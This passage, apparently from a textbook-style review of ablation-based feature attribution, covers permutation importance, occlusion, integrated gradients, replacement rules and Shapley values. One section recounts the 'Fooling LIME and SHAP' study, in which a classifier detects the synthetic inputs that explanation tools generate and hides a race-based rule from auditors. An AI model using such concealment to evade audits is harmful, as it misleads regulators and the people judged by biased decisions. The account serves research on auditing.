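His solution, called permutation importance, was to shuffle a variable's values instead of deleting the variable. For each tree, he took the examples left out of its sample, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them through the tree. He then combined the votes of all the trees and calculated how much the error rate had risen. Shuffling keeps every individual value realistic but breaks its connection with the correct answer.

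For one dataset, Breiman trained a random forest to predict the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue among the members tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue was wrong 4.3 percent of the time, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

In a dataset on diabetes, variable 2 had the highest importance, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for one that used all the variables. Adding variable 6 reduced the error to 26.4 percent, but adding variable 8, which had ranked higher in importance, reduced it only to 29.4 percent. Breiman attributed this to variable 8 carrying some of the same information as variable 2. If two useful variables were identical, the trees would use each about equally often and shuffling either would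 increase the error equally, but a forest that already had one would gain nothing from the other.

Permutation importance therefore measures how much an existing forest relies on a variable for its accuracy. Finding out how much worse a new forest would be without that variable requires training one. Breiman did both, and described his approach as "only a beginning".

His scores describe a whole dataset, but in 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko applied the idea to single predictions, such as a model's estimate of one patient's risk. They withheld the value of one variable at a time and measured how much the predicted probability changed. For most models, they did this by averaging the predictions over the values the variable could have taken. They took a fall to mean that the actual value had supported the prediction, and a rise to mean that it had counted against it. Their method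 doesn't use a model's internals, so it can explain a neural network and a decision tree in the same way. But because it withholds only one variable at a time, it gives the OR filter's two words low scores, as deletion does.

### Covering parts of a photograph

By 2013, neural networks had become much better at classifying photographs, but it was unclear whether they recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested this by sliding a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the network's probability for the correct label, its most probable label, and how active one group of internal units was. They plotted the probability of the correct label as a heat map, now usually called an occlusion map.

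When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects in the scene. Their three published examples support this, though the Pomeranian example also shows that the network had detected the ball and could label the image from it when the face was hidden.

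In a photograph of a car, the most active group of units in the fifth layer responded to some text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. This made sense because the label was "car wheel", according to *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024). In another photograph, the most active group responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog. Strong activity was therefore a poor guide to what determined the output, as it can be in brain scans.

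Zeiler and Fergus also used masking to study what the network represented. They covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five dogs and recorded which internal units became more or less active. If the network treats left eyes as the same kind of thing in different dogs, covering them should change the same units in the same direction. In the fifth layer, covering eyes or noses produced more consistent changes across dogs (disagreement scores of about 0.07 to 0.08) than covering random parts (0.11). By the seventh layer, the difference had almost disappeared. Five photographs is a small sample, but the experiment measures changes inside the network, so it is better evidence about internal processing than a change in the label.

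*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the grey square as a prime example of methods that modify the input and mentions a later version that uses a patch of random pixels. Bau notes that the patch's shape is also arbitrary and that each photograph needs hundreds of runs.

### Erasing words and the numbers that represent them

Language offers more levels at which to remove something. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single numbers from these vectors, hidden units and whole words. They set a number or a unit to zero and deleted words outright. Their measure of importance was

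*I* = average of (*L* without the part − *L* with it) / (*L* with it),

where *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. (Their printed formula subtracts in the other order, but the scores they report fit this one.) It is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance with a different measure of error, expressed as a proportion of the original error.

In networks trained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, the highest-scoring words were ones like "masterpiece" and "dreadful". "Masterpiece" scored 104 in the most accurate of three networks, 32 in the next and 3.3 in the least accurate. Li and colleagues thought that the better networks focused more on such words, presumably because those networks contain gates that control the flow of information. They may be right, but dividing by the original error exaggerates the difference, because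 a more confident network can get a higher score without relying more on the word. For example, if erasing a word adds 1 to the error *L*, the score is about 100 if the network had given the correct label a probability of 0.99, but only about 1.4 if it had given 0.5.

Negative scores helped to find the network's mistakes. One review called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", and the network was better at recognising the review as negative when Li and colleagues erased "revelatory". Another praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and the network did better without "bonehead". They inferred from such cases that the network had trouble when the context cancelled or reversed a word's usual sentiment. Erasing a word is quite a direct test of whether it misleads the network.

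In a widely used set of word vectors called GloVe, the 31st number in each vector dominated almost every task. When Li and colleagues removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th dominated instead. When they removed both, importance spread over many of the others, and the retrained networks performed as well as before. Both numbers were correlated with how common a word is. The original networks therefore relied on the 31st number even though the tasks didn't require it. Removing any single unit did less damage in the higher layers, where importance was spread more evenly.

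To handle groups of words, they trained a second program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's label. For the OR filter, that set would be "prize" and "winner".

### Gradients as very small ablations

All these methods need a separate run for each thing removed. A gradient needs only one pass backwards through the network to give a number for every pixel, which is why, as Bau explains, researchers turned to gradients when occlusion proved slow. The gradient for input *i* is

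∂*f*/∂*x*_i = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *x*_i lowered by ε)] / ε.

The top of the fraction is an ablation score for lowering the input by a tiny amount, and the bottom is that amount. Gradient saliency uses the result as an attribution score, often after multiplying it by *x*_i. In a linear model, this product is exactly how much the output would drop if *x*_i were zero. Putting Mozer and Smolensky's gate on an input and measuring the output instead of the error gives the same product.

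In other models, a tiny change can have no effect even when complete removal has a large one. Take a continuous version of the OR filter, in which *x* is the number of forbidden words and the output is *x* up to a maximum of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function as their example and write it as

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. For a message with both words, *x* = 2 and the output is 1. The output is already at its maximum, so lowering *x* slightly changes nothing and the gradient is 0. Yet with no forbidden words the output would be 0. The function is saturated at this input, and its gradient gives the words no credit for a flag that they alone caused.

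Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, is to start from a baseline input that stands for the absence of any signal and move in a straight line to the actual input, adding up gradients along the way. If *x*′ is the baseline, the score of input *i* is

IG_i = (*x*_i − *x*′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*_i dα.

In the example, the baseline is 0. Four evenly spaced points on the way to 2 are enough to see the calculation.

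| Value of *x* on the path | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance travelled is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in output from the baseline. Integrated gradients scores always sum to this change, a property called completeness. If we treat "prize" and "winner" as separate inputs, each travels a distance of 1 and scores 0.5, although deleting either one alone gives a score of 0.

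All of this credit comes from the first half of the path, where the message contains less than half of each word. No such message exists, so the method, like occlusion, depends on how a model responds to artificial inputs. The scores also depend on the path. If we add all of "prize" before any of "winner", "prize" gets 1 and "winner" gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because, by their theorem, it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. The scores depend on the baseline too, and they recommended a black image for photographs and a zero vector for words.

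Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measured it in Inception, an image classifier, by raising the brightness of 30 random photographs from black to normal. The score for the final label levelled off for every photograph, in most cases at about a fifth of normal brightness. Gradients at the original photograph therefore mostly describe a region where the score barely changes.

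One photograph of a camera had a score of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly to 0.9966. They concluded that the areas were irrelevant and the gradients misleading. That is very plausible, but the ablation doesn't prove it. They note elsewhere in the same paper that ablation can understate the effect of overdetermined causes, and here the camera was still in view, which may have been enough to keep the score high.

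Integrated gradients typically need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, far fewer calculations than ablating each pixel in turn. They also helped to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a particular target, such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to examine the network's architecture, and they found that it didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. They said that their method did not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". They also required an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs, however different their internals.

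### Methods in use now

To score inputs, researchers now generally use gradients rather than covering parts of an image with a grey square. Bau describes integrated gradients as probably the most widespread gradient-based method for making maps of these scores. Standard software such as Captum, or Inseq for language models, lets researchers apply several of these methods without writing their own code.

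Researchers now often try to remove a concept from a network instead of a single unit, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes as a common use of ablation. For example, a researcher might edit a network's activations to erase the concept "dog". The edit succeeds if the network gets worse at captioning pictures of dogs but otherwise behaves as before. Setting individual units to zero is a crude way to erase a concept, because one unit often responds to several concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes suppressing a unit strongly only when its activation falls in a range distinctive of the target concept.

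Another approach is to train a simple linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations, remove the information that the classifier uses, and repeat with a new classifier. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) warns that the concept can still influence the output after linear classifiers can barely detect it. The network may encode the concept nonlinearly or in other units, or may already have used it in later steps. The paper instead proposes running the same image classifier on a matched image that lacks the visual cue, and using the resulting activations as the target for editing a selected part of the original ones. The layer to edit is chosen separately for each image and cue.

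## What stands in for a removed input

Since most models can't run with an input missing, every ablation score depends on a replacement rule.

Let *x*_S be the inputs we keep, *X*_rest the inputs we remove, and *F*(*x*_S) the output we assign to the model when only *x*_S is available. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes fourteen ways of defining *F* across 26 explanation methods. Most of these definitions are variants of five rules.

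### Five replacement rules

The simplest rule uses a fixed value *r*, such as zero, grey or the input's average:

*F*(*x*_S) = *f*(*x*_S, *r*).

Replacing an input with a fixed value takes a single run of the model. People often choose zero because it seems neutral, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, see no clear justification for that or any other fixed value. Black is a colour like any other, but integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, even in a photograph of a black camera, because it multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Deleting a word from a sentence requires no replacement value, but it gives the network a different and often ungrammatical sentence.

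In 2017 Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi used a blur instead. They searched for a small region of a photograph that, when blurred, would sharply lower the model's score. A blur leaves no block of flat colour for the network to react to, but Covert and colleagues argue that it doesn't fully remove anything. Their definition requires *F* to give the same result for any two inputs that agree on the parts we keep, but a blurred region still depends on what was there. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains. If blurring a region barely changes the model's score, that may mean only that the model didn't need the detail.

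The marginal rule draws replacements from the data without regard to the inputs we keep, and averages the outputs:

*F*(*x*_S) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)].

Breiman's shuffling does this for one variable at a time. Because the draws are random, Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* gives each score a confidence interval. The score is the average rise in error, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of it.

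The conditional rule draws only replacements that go with the inputs we keep:

*F*(*x*_S) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

For a small table of data, we can average the model's output over the rows that match *x*_S. With many inputs, hardly any rows match, so researchers have to model the data instead, for example with an image generator that fills in the missing region.

Finally, we can train a new model without the input and use its output. With 20 inputs, removing one at a time takes 20 new models, but covering every subset would take more than a million. The larger problem is that none of these new models is the one we wanted to explain.

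### Two correlated words

Suppose that, of 1,000 messages, 450 contain both "prize" and "winner", 450 contain neither, 50 contain only "prize" and 50 contain only "winner". Each word appears in half of the messages, and the two usually appear together. The spam filter that checks only for "prize" receives a message with both words and outputs 1.

| What we keep | Output under the marginal rule | Output under the conditional rule |
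|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "prize" | 1 | 1 |
| "winner" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the marginal rule, we draw the replacement for "prize" from all the mail, half of which contains the word. Under the conditional rule, we draw it only from the 500 messages that contain "winner", 450 of which also contain "prize".

We can score each word by removing it from the full message, by adding it to an empty one, or by averaging the two results. When there are only two words, this average is the Shapley value.

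| | "prize", marginal | "winner", marginal | "prize", conditional | "winner", conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from the full message | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Added to nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The marginal rule never gives "winner" any credit. The conditional rule gives it two fifths of the total, although the filter doesn't look for it, and removing "prize" costs only 0.1 because "winner" is such a good clue that "prize" was there. If the words always appeared together, removing "prize" would score 0 and the averages would be equal. (Plain deletion gives "prize" a score of 1, since a deleted word is always gone, whereas a marginal draw puts it back half the time.)

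Retraining gives the same result as the conditional rule here. If the right answer is to flag exactly the messages with "prize", a new filter that can see only "winner" should learn to output 0.9 when that word is present. Covert and colleagues prove that the two rules agree when every model is as accurate as its inputs allow. Real models are less accurate than that, so the agreement is approximate.

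### Which rule is right?

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional rule on grounds of probability. A classifier's output is an estimate of the probability of a label given the whole input, so *F*(*x*_S) should be an estimate of its probability given only part of the input. The laws of probability connect the two:

p(*y* | *x*_S) = Σ p(*y* | *x*_S, *x*_rest) · p(*x*_rest | *x*_S),

where the sum runs over all possible values of the missing inputs. If we put the model's own estimates in the first factor on the right, the result is the conditional rule. Covert and colleagues prove that no other rule is compatible with both the model and the actual distribution of the data. A fixed value is compatible only with an imaginary world in which the missing inputs always have that value, and the marginal rule fits the data only if the kept and removed inputs are independent. In the example, someone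 who knows only that a message contains "winner" should expect the filter to flag it nine times in ten, and the marginal rule's answer of 0.5 is simply a bad forecast.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that forecasting is the wrong task. They rely on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. Finding "winner" in a message is evidence that "prize" is there too, but typing "winner" into a message doesn't make "prize" appear. An explanation of the filter should say what happens when we set its inputs, and for that

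E[output | do(*X*_S = *x*_S)] = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)],

where "do" marks a value that we set. The right-hand side is the marginal rule.

In the world, the inputs may well affect one another, so Janzing and colleagues separate a feature of the object, such as a patient's real blood pressure, from the number that someone enters into the program. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the entry without changing the patient's blood pressure, and the other entries then stay as they were. To calculate the effect on the output, we need to know only that the program's inputs cause its output.

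The dispute had practical consequences for SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to score a model's inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined it with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues thought the definition was wrong and the marginal rule was the correct one to use.

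Their experiments add less than their argument does. In one, they picked four measurements at random from a dataset of smartphone movements and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Over 1,000 runs, the marginal rule's scores were closer than the conditional rule's to the true scores, which they defined as each input's coefficient times its distance from its average. But for a linear model the marginal rule gives exactly that, apart from sampling error, and someone who favours the conditional rule would reject the definition.

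The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Covert and colleagues concede that the conditional rule can make an input look important when the model doesn't use it, and that the marginal rule may be better for finding out how a model calculates its predictions. They recommend the conditional rule for finding relationships in the data and hidden influences. For example, if a lender's model reads postcodes but not race, and race is in the records, the conditional rule can reveal that the decisions correlate with race. The marginal rule would give race a score of 0, which is correct about the model's calculation but could badly mislead a regulator.

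The marginal rule is therefore the better starting point for the reliance claim, because it always gives a score of zero to an input that the function ignores. An input that the function uses can also score zero, since positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that if we square each change in output before averaging over the data and the marginal draws, the score is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the input. Neither rule helps with the mechanism claim, since both use only outputs.

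### Causes in the world

Some users want to know which things in the world affect the quantity that a model predicts. Neither the marginal rule nor the conditional rule answers this. Suppose that "prize" and "winner" appear together because spammers copy the same template. Adding "winner" to a message wouldn't cause anyone to add "prize", so "winner" has no influence on the filter, even indirectly, and the conditional rule's 0.2 reflects only a correlation. If one input does cause another, the marginal rule misses the first input's indirect effect.

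*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses this by using knowledge of what causes what to divide an input's total effect into a direct part and a part that passes through other inputs. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) do the same for integrated gradients, which is much faster to compute than Shapley values when there are thousands of inputs. Their main application is genetics. A transcription factor is a protein that controls how active other genes are. A model that predicts a cell's condition may use the activity of a controlled gene instead of the activity of the factor's own gene. Ordinary methods then rank the controlled gene first, even though a biologist is looking for the factor.

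The method needs a diagram of which inputs cause which. For every input with known causes, Michiels and colleagues train a small model to predict it from them, and write

*x*_i = *c*_i(the causes of *x*_i) + *h*_i,

where *c*_i is the predicted part and *h*_i is whatever remains. As the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values, the method credits the change in *c*_i to the causes and the change in *h*_i to the input itself.

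Suppose a model outputs the activity of gene 2, and each unit of activity in gene 1 adds 0.8 units to gene 2. In one cell, both genes have an activity of 1, and the baseline is 0. Integrated gradients gives gene 2 a score of 1 and gene 1 a score of 0. The causal version gives gene 2 a score of 0.2 and gene 1 a score of 0.8. The model doesn't use gene 1, and Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that their method breaks the usual requirement that unused inputs score zero.

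In simulations with known causes, the method's rankings matched the true causal effects about as well as those from causal Shapley values, and the method ran in minutes instead of hours. It also did better than integrated gradients at identifying the transcription factors behind real cells' response to interferon, an immune signal, even though the causal diagram was only approximate. Any mistake in the diagram carries over to the scores. Because the scores describe the cell and the model together, they would mislead anyone using them to check which inputs the model uses.

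### Combinations that never occur

The problem with the marginal rule is that it can create combinations of inputs that are rare in real data. In the example, half of its replacement messages contain "winner" without "prize", but only a tenth of real messages with "winner" do. With other data, the combinations can be impossible. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men.

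Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested what this does to permutation importance. They generated data from a known formula,

*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + 0*x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇ + 0.8*x*₈ + 1.2*x*₉ + 1.5*x*₁₀ + noise,

with every input spread evenly between 0 and 1. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 examples, shuffled each input in turn, and averaged the resulting rankings over 50 repetitions. When the inputs were independent, all three models ranked them correctly. When *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked those two above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which have the same coefficient, and frequently above *x*₉, which has a larger one. The linear model still got the order right.

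A simpler case shows why. Let *y* depend on *x*₁ alone, with *x*₂ closely correlated with *x*₁, so that the data lie along the diagonal of a square. Each tree in the forest divides the square into rectangles and predicts the average of the training examples in each. A rectangle that covers an empty corner must extend to the diagonal to include any examples, and it may extend horizontally or vertically. As a result, the forest correctly ignores *x*₂ near the diagonal but not in the corners, where it had no training examples, and shuffling moves many of the test points into those corners.

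Hooker and Mentch call such scores misleading. They are a misleading guide to the formula, but they accurately describe the trained forest, which does respond to *x*₂ in the corners. Janzing and colleagues' argument still holds, since shuffling does intervene on the model, but much of the score then comes from a region of inputs that the model may never have to handle.

Borgonovo and colleagues propose several ways to keep the replacements realistic. One converts each input to a standard normal scale, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the prediction errors among the examples, and converts the results back. A replacement then differs from the original only in the part that the other inputs don't predict. Borgonovo and colleagues report large improvements in identifying the important inputs, and prove that the new examples follow the original distribution if the inputs depend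 on one another in the way that jointly normal variables do. They reuse Hooker and Mentch's test, which favours the method because its inputs meet that condition.

This is a version of the conditional rule and has the same drawback of measuring only what an input adds to the others, so "prize" scores 0.1. Another of their proposals avoids both problems by making smaller changes. It cuts an input's range into short intervals and, for each real example, compares the model's outputs at the two ends of the interval that the example falls in. The test points stay close to real ones, but the comparisons show little about what a large change would do.

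### Text with words missing

Deleting words or blacking out patches can produce inputs unlike anything in training, whereas mixing values from different rows of a table at least keeps each value one that appears in the data. Murray and Gold's viewers faced similarly unusual inputs when they had to judge shapes through scattered holes.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important word from a sentence, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They tested one model that answers questions about a paragraph, one that answers questions about a picture, and one that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. They shortened only the question or the second sentence.

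The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average and the sentences to 1.5. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", was reduced to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People given the shortened questions scored 32 percent on the paragraphs and 41 percent on the pictures, compared with 81 and 76 percent for people given the full questions. People asked to choose between Feng and colleagues' shortened versions and versions with random words removed showed little preference.

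Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, arguing that the models had never had to handle meaningless questions and so had not learned to be unsure. This is plausible, but some of the shortened inputs may still have contained useful information. The paragraph about Tesla was still there, and it may have had one obvious answer to almost any question. When the original pair of sentences contradicted each other, people still got 61 percent right from the shortened version, compared with 76 percent from the full one. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for caution. It reports image classifiers that stayed confident with 95 percent of a picture masked, but it also shows that the border pixels of photographs were enough to train and test a classifier, so a pattern that means nothing to people can still be a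 real regularity in the data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a more exact account of what is wrong with unfamiliar inputs. They argue that for any one trained model, the output changed because we changed the input, and that a model used to such inputs would be a different model. They therefore reject the usual complaint that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange.

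The trouble, in their view, is that people expect a score to reflect what the network learned, but it can also reflect things the network didn't learn. Suppose we train a network to judge single words as positive or negative, then explain its judgments by replacing each word with a special mask symbol. Each score is the output for the word minus the output for the symbol. Since the symbol never appeared in training, the output for it depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values, so every score depends partly on those accidents too.

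To see how much the replacement rule matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. They took a smaller fall to mean that the altered text was less strange to the model. They compared five rules:

- stopping the network from attending to the removed words
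- putting the mask symbol in their place
- deleting them
- setting their word vectors to zero
- filling the gaps with a language model and averaging over the results

Blocking attention and using the mask symbol reduced accuracy least. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.5 points more accuracy with zero vectors than with the mask symbol, and RoBERTa lost up to 4.7 points more with deletion than with blocked attention. Filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule. This is surprising because filling the gaps is the conditional rule and should produce the most natural text. It may be that accuracy is a poor measure of strangeness here. A language model that has to invent most of a review may write a natural one that expresses the opposite opinion.

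Hase and colleagues propose adding to the training data a copy of each example that keeps its label but has between 50 and 95 percent of its words removed. This raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between rules, while accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The method does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

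Feng and colleagues also retrained their models on shortened text, but they taught the models to be as unsure as possible about it. Accuracy on full text barely changed, and the shortest questions about paragraphs that kept the model's answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. So one team taught models to guess the label from a fragment, and the other taught them to withhold judgment. Either kind of training makes fragments familiar, yet the same word could get quite different scores from the two models. Familiarity alone doesn't determine what a model ought to do when something is missing. (By Covert and colleagues' analysis, training a model to guess the label from random fragments pushes it towards the conditional rule.)

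### Pictures with patches missing

Jain and colleagues compared two kinds of network on 10,000 photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, requires a complete picture, so they blacked out square patches. A vision transformer takes in a picture as separate patches, each labelled with its position, so they could leave patches out altogether.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out half of each picture, ResNet-50 gave many of the pictures labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because a grid of black squares looks like these objects. Even with a quarter blacked out, its answers had little to do with the original object, and they changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The transformer usually kept its answer or changed to a related one.

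Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, a method that switches random groups of image regions off, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum to them, using the weights as attribution scores. They ran it with eight different colours as the replacement. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under one colour matched those under another barely more than randomly chosen regions would, so the resulting map largely reflects the choice of colour rather than the network.

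This comparison changes both the network and the replacement rule, so it doesn't settle which of them matters. Jain and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches blacked out, and it became much steadier. Because the kind of network and the black patches were the same as before, this suggests that the instability came mainly from the patches being unfamiliar.

The problem persists in recent work. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for attribution because, in the examples it shows, ResNet-50 mislabels masked photographs that transformers still classify correctly with the patches left out. But most of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards. A language model trained on much of the web, including a great deal of garbled text, may be less affected by a missing word than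 BERT was, so the size of the effect has to be measured again for each new kind of model.

### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

In all these cases the model's odd behaviour on synthetic inputs is an accident. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, that someone could arrange it on purpose. Both methods explain a decision by running the model on many altered versions of a person's record, and altered records tend to look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell them apart and built a classifier around it:

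output = biased rule, if the record looks real; harmless rule, if it looks synthetic.

For criminal defendants' records, the biased rule predicted reoffending from race, and the harmless rule used features unrelated to race. The model applied the biased rule to almost all real defendants. It mostly applied the harmless rule to the inputs that LIME and SHAP generated, so their explanations could attribute the decisions to the harmless features and hide the role of race.

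Every edit claim in such an explanation is true, but the reliance claim is false for nearly everyone the classifier judges. The deception depends on how well its detector can tell replacement records from real ones, and an auditor could get around it by comparing decisions about real defendants who differ in race and little else. The conditional rule would also make the deception harder, because its replacement records resemble real ones, but it would assign some of the credit for race to any inputs that correlate with race.

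## Sharing credit among inputs that act together

A better replacement rule doesn't solve the OR filter's problem, because whatever we put in place of "prize", "winner" is still in the message and the filter still flags it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", whose result stays the same if we hide either value. They were criticising an earlier method that Kononenko had developed with Robnik-Šikonja.

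He and Štrumbelj solved this by removing every possible combination of inputs and then dividing the credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out what each player in a cooperative game could expect to gain from it. A game in this sense is a function *v* that gives every group of players *S* a worth *v*(*S*), with an empty group worth 0. For attribution, the players are the *n* inputs. The worth of *S* is the model's output when we keep the inputs in *S* and replace the rest, minus its output when we replace them all. The Shapley value of input *i* is

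φ_i = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that group. The first is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. So the formula adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages what *i* adds when its turn comes.

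The two spam filters have only two orders to consider. Using deletion as the replacement rule, each word adds the following:

| Order | "prize", OR | "winner", OR | "prize", AND | "winner", AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "winner" first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The OR filter's words now get credit, and the AND filter's scores add up to 1 instead of 2. But each word now scores 0.5 in both filters, so the scores no longer distinguish the two. Single deletions gave each word 0 in the OR filter and 1 in the AND filter, so the sender could tell whether removing one word would get the message through.

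The case for using this average is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any group scores 0.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two games.

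(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry lists Shapley's own three axioms, one of which covers both efficiency and the dummy rule.) Symmetry and efficiency alone explain the tie between the filters. In each filter, the two words are interchangeable and there is one flag to divide, so each word must get half.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko averaged the output over all possible values of a missing input, treating each value as equally likely, rather than deleting the input. This gives each value a score of 1/8 in "1 OR 1" and 3/8 in "1 AND 1". The scores differ only because the two filters have different starting points. With both values unknown, the average output is 3/4 for OR and 1/4 for AND. Both filters output 1 when both values are 1, which leaves 1/4 for OR and 3/4 for AND to divide equally between the two values.

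### Interactions

The information that distinguishes the filters is still there before the last step of the calculation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko define the interaction of two inputs as what the pair is worth beyond the worth of each alone:

*I*(1, 2) = *v*(1, 2) − *v*(1) − *v*(2).

With deletion, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the OR filter and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the AND filter. A negative interaction indicates that the inputs duplicate each other, and a positive one that they depend on each other. For larger groups, the interaction is the group's worth minus the worth of every member and the interactions of every smaller group within it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that an input's Shapley value is its own worth plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. Each input therefore gets 1 − ½ = ½ for the OR filter and 0 + ½ = ½ for the AND filter.

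Reporting interactions alongside Shapley values can show the logic that the values hide. This works well for two words, but 20 inputs have 190 pairs and so many larger groups that in practice people report the pairs at most. Even a full list of interactions would describe only how the output responds to deletions.

### From random orders to LIME and SHAP

The number of groups also makes the Shapley value slow to calculate. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague trained a separate model for every subset of the inputs. Their 2010 method needs only the original model. It draws random orders of the inputs and random replacement values, records what each input adds to the model's output, and averages the results.

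Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, got scores from many ablated inputs in another way. Their method, LIME, which Jain and colleagues tested on photographs, works as follows for a text classifier:

1. Delete random sets of words from the message to make many altered versions.
2. Run the classifier on each version.
3. Give each version a weight that falls as it gets further from the original, using exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
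4. Choose a small number of words, and find the weighted sum of those words' presence or absence that best matches the classifier's outputs.

The coefficients in that sum are the attribution scores.

In one test, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 percent of new examples. LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. This is a good use of the method because the scores led to a check of the data, which revealed a fault that could not be seen from the accuracy figure.

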